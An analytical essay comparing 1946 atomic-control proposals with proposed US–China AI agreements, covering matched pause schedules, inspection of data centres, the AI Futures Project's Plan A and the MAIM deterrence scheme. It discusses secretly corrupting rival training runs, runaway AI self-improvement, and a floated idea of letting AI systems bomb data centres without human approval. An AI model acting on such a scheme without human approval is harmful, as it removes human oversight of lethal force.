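In the model, an ultimatum works by making refusal worse. If refusing the plan meant a war worth −10 to the Soviet Union, accepting it would be better, even at the risk of −5 under the American order of steps. But Stalin would have had to believe the threat, and in 1946 the United States had too few bombs, bases and known targets to carry it out quickly.

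Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb made a strike seem unnecessary as well as difficult. When the Soviet test proved him wrong, it was too late to prevent a Soviet bomb. A strike also faced political resistance. In September 1950 the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he talked to a reporter about destroying the Soviet atomic sites. That month President Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

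Even with better bombers, Russell's plan would have had another weakness. A government that signed under threat of attack would have had a strong reason to build a bomb in secret, so inspectors would have needed even more access. The United States would also have had to renew the threat whenever that government kept an inspector out of a factory.

### Who would stop first in an AI agreement

The United States leads China in AI by much less than it led the Soviet Union in atomic weapons. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States stopped first under an agreement, it would therefore lose its lead while inspectors were still setting up their equipment. China would fall further behind if it went first.

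In a pause on AI training, neither side has to go first, because both could stop new training runs on the same day. They could also start again, whereas the United States could not quickly have rebuilt its bombs after handing over the plants. Each side would lose only the progress it missed, provided that the other side really had paused. The period in which a side is vulnerable would therefore be shorter and less dangerous than under the 1946 proposals.

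Other steps are harder to reverse. A country that declares its data centres tells its rival where they are, and a company that publishes its training methods cannot make them secret again. China would probably lose more by declaring sites, because its government is more secretive and may hold chips that Washington does not know about. American companies are ahead, so the United States would lose more if both sides published their methods. Under a matched schedule, China could declare the chips in one region in return for a set of published American methods. The United States could also relax its export controls on chips in stages.

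The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes these steps in a different order. According to *Executive summary*, a Substack post about the plan, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure. The whole world would then pause new training runs, and inspectors would probably check only that the machines were running existing models. Training would resume after long negotiations, once companies had agreed to publish their methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the hardware controls: joint control of new chips, an agreed record of where existing chips are, and data centres that both sides can audit.

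Plan A therefore puts an early, reversible ban before the full system of control. The Soviet proposal of 1946 also put the ban first, but it offered no inspectors at that stage and would have destroyed the weapons permanently. In Plan A, the American loss comes later, when the methods become public. As Astral Codex Ten points out, China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The Soviet Union might have seen a similar gain if the United States had offered to disclose its know-how before anyone inspected Soviet mines.

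Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China declare and consolidate their chips while limits on training take effect. They accept that this would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information. Amodei would start with American companies and leave an agreement with authoritarian governments until last, though he allows some overlap. His order exposes the United States to less risk from a Chinese breach, but a slowdown that excluded China could shrink the American lead in the meantime.

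Coe and Vaynman's two conditions apply to AI too. Companies own most large data centres, so inspecting them is safer than inspecting a military base, and much about American data centres is already public. But inspectors who work inside a data centre might copy a valuable AI model or learn what a customer is doing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related dilemma that states want to limit military competition without losing the civilian uses of the same technology. Inspectors need a tool, similar to the missile-factory sensor, that can detect whether chips are training a new model without revealing anything about the model.

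### Threatening the data centres

Scher and colleagues propose export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that stay outside their agreement, and would disrupt those countries' development of superintelligence if these measures failed. Enforcement would be much weaker against the United States or China, because either could block the Executive Council. If either broke the agreement, the other would have to respond on its own, as Lippmann expected of the great powers in 1946.

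Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to base deterrence on this kind of response. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, physically attack a data centre. The scheme does not require a council vote, so no country can block the response with a veto.

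MAIM is preventive war on a smaller scale, and it is more believable than Russell's ultimatum because a government can damage a computer project without fighting its way across Europe. However, rivals would have to decide what counts as an aggressive bid, and the consultants' rule on uranium mines avoided that kind of judgement about intentions. Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that countries threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. A believable threat of this kind would weaken MAIM, because rivals would hesitate to sabotage even a dangerous project.

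Coe and Vaynman identified another problem. Sabotage sets a rival back whether or not the rival has broken any rule, so if governments expect to gain from sabotage, a country that follows the rules is still not safe.

The AI Futures Project tries to solve this by writing the threat into the agreement, so that both sides deliberately accept the vulnerability that ruined inspection in 1946. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction" a version of MAIM. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted messages. If China detected an American violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the machines.

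The threat has to be strong because Plan A restricts improvements in software but lets countries keep building computers. Forethought points out that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would take a year without the extra computers would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

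Forethought therefore doubts that a rival could detect a violation and respond in time. The violator might copy its new models elsewhere before the rival attacked its data centres, or send troops to defend them. Adding countries makes responding harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its machines near China and some near the United States, neither country could destroy them all without the other's help.

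Its most serious objection is that the victim might not want to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American machines and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Forethought says that destroying the machines would leave China further behind, because both countries would keep older chips in storage and the United States has far more of them. China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which by then might be most of the physical economy. A government would do this only if it were still convinced that the race would end in disaster, and a new government might not be.

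As a possible remedy, Forethought mentions letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but a false alarm far more damaging. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make any agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even though it complied. Forethought leans towards having countries stop building computers first and let software improve slowly, so that a breakdown would release less pent-up progress. However, software improvements are more likely to leak to secret projects.

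### Testing matched steps

Rivals could try matched steps before they trusted each other. War on the Rocks notes that countries have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. The United States and China could each begin by opening one large data centre to inspectors. The inspectors would try to determine whether the chips there were training a new model, while a separate team tried to learn military or commercial secrets from everything the inspectors recorded. If the inspectors succeeded and the other team failed, both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions would hold for that kind of site.

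The two governments could then stop all large training runs for thirty days and restart them. Each would learn whether it could check the other's pause and whether its relative position had changed. A month is too short to show that a pause of several years would hold, but both governments would learn from a failure.

Before agreeing to a longer schedule, each government could ask its defence staff to estimate how the country would fare if the agreement collapsed after each round. If either staff found that its country would do better to stop after a particular round than to finish the schedule, negotiators would need to divide that round or add a concession from the other side. They would also need evidence that a country could detect a violation and respond before the violator gained a lasting advantage. With the computing power that Plan A projects for 2040, the response might have to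 come within hours.
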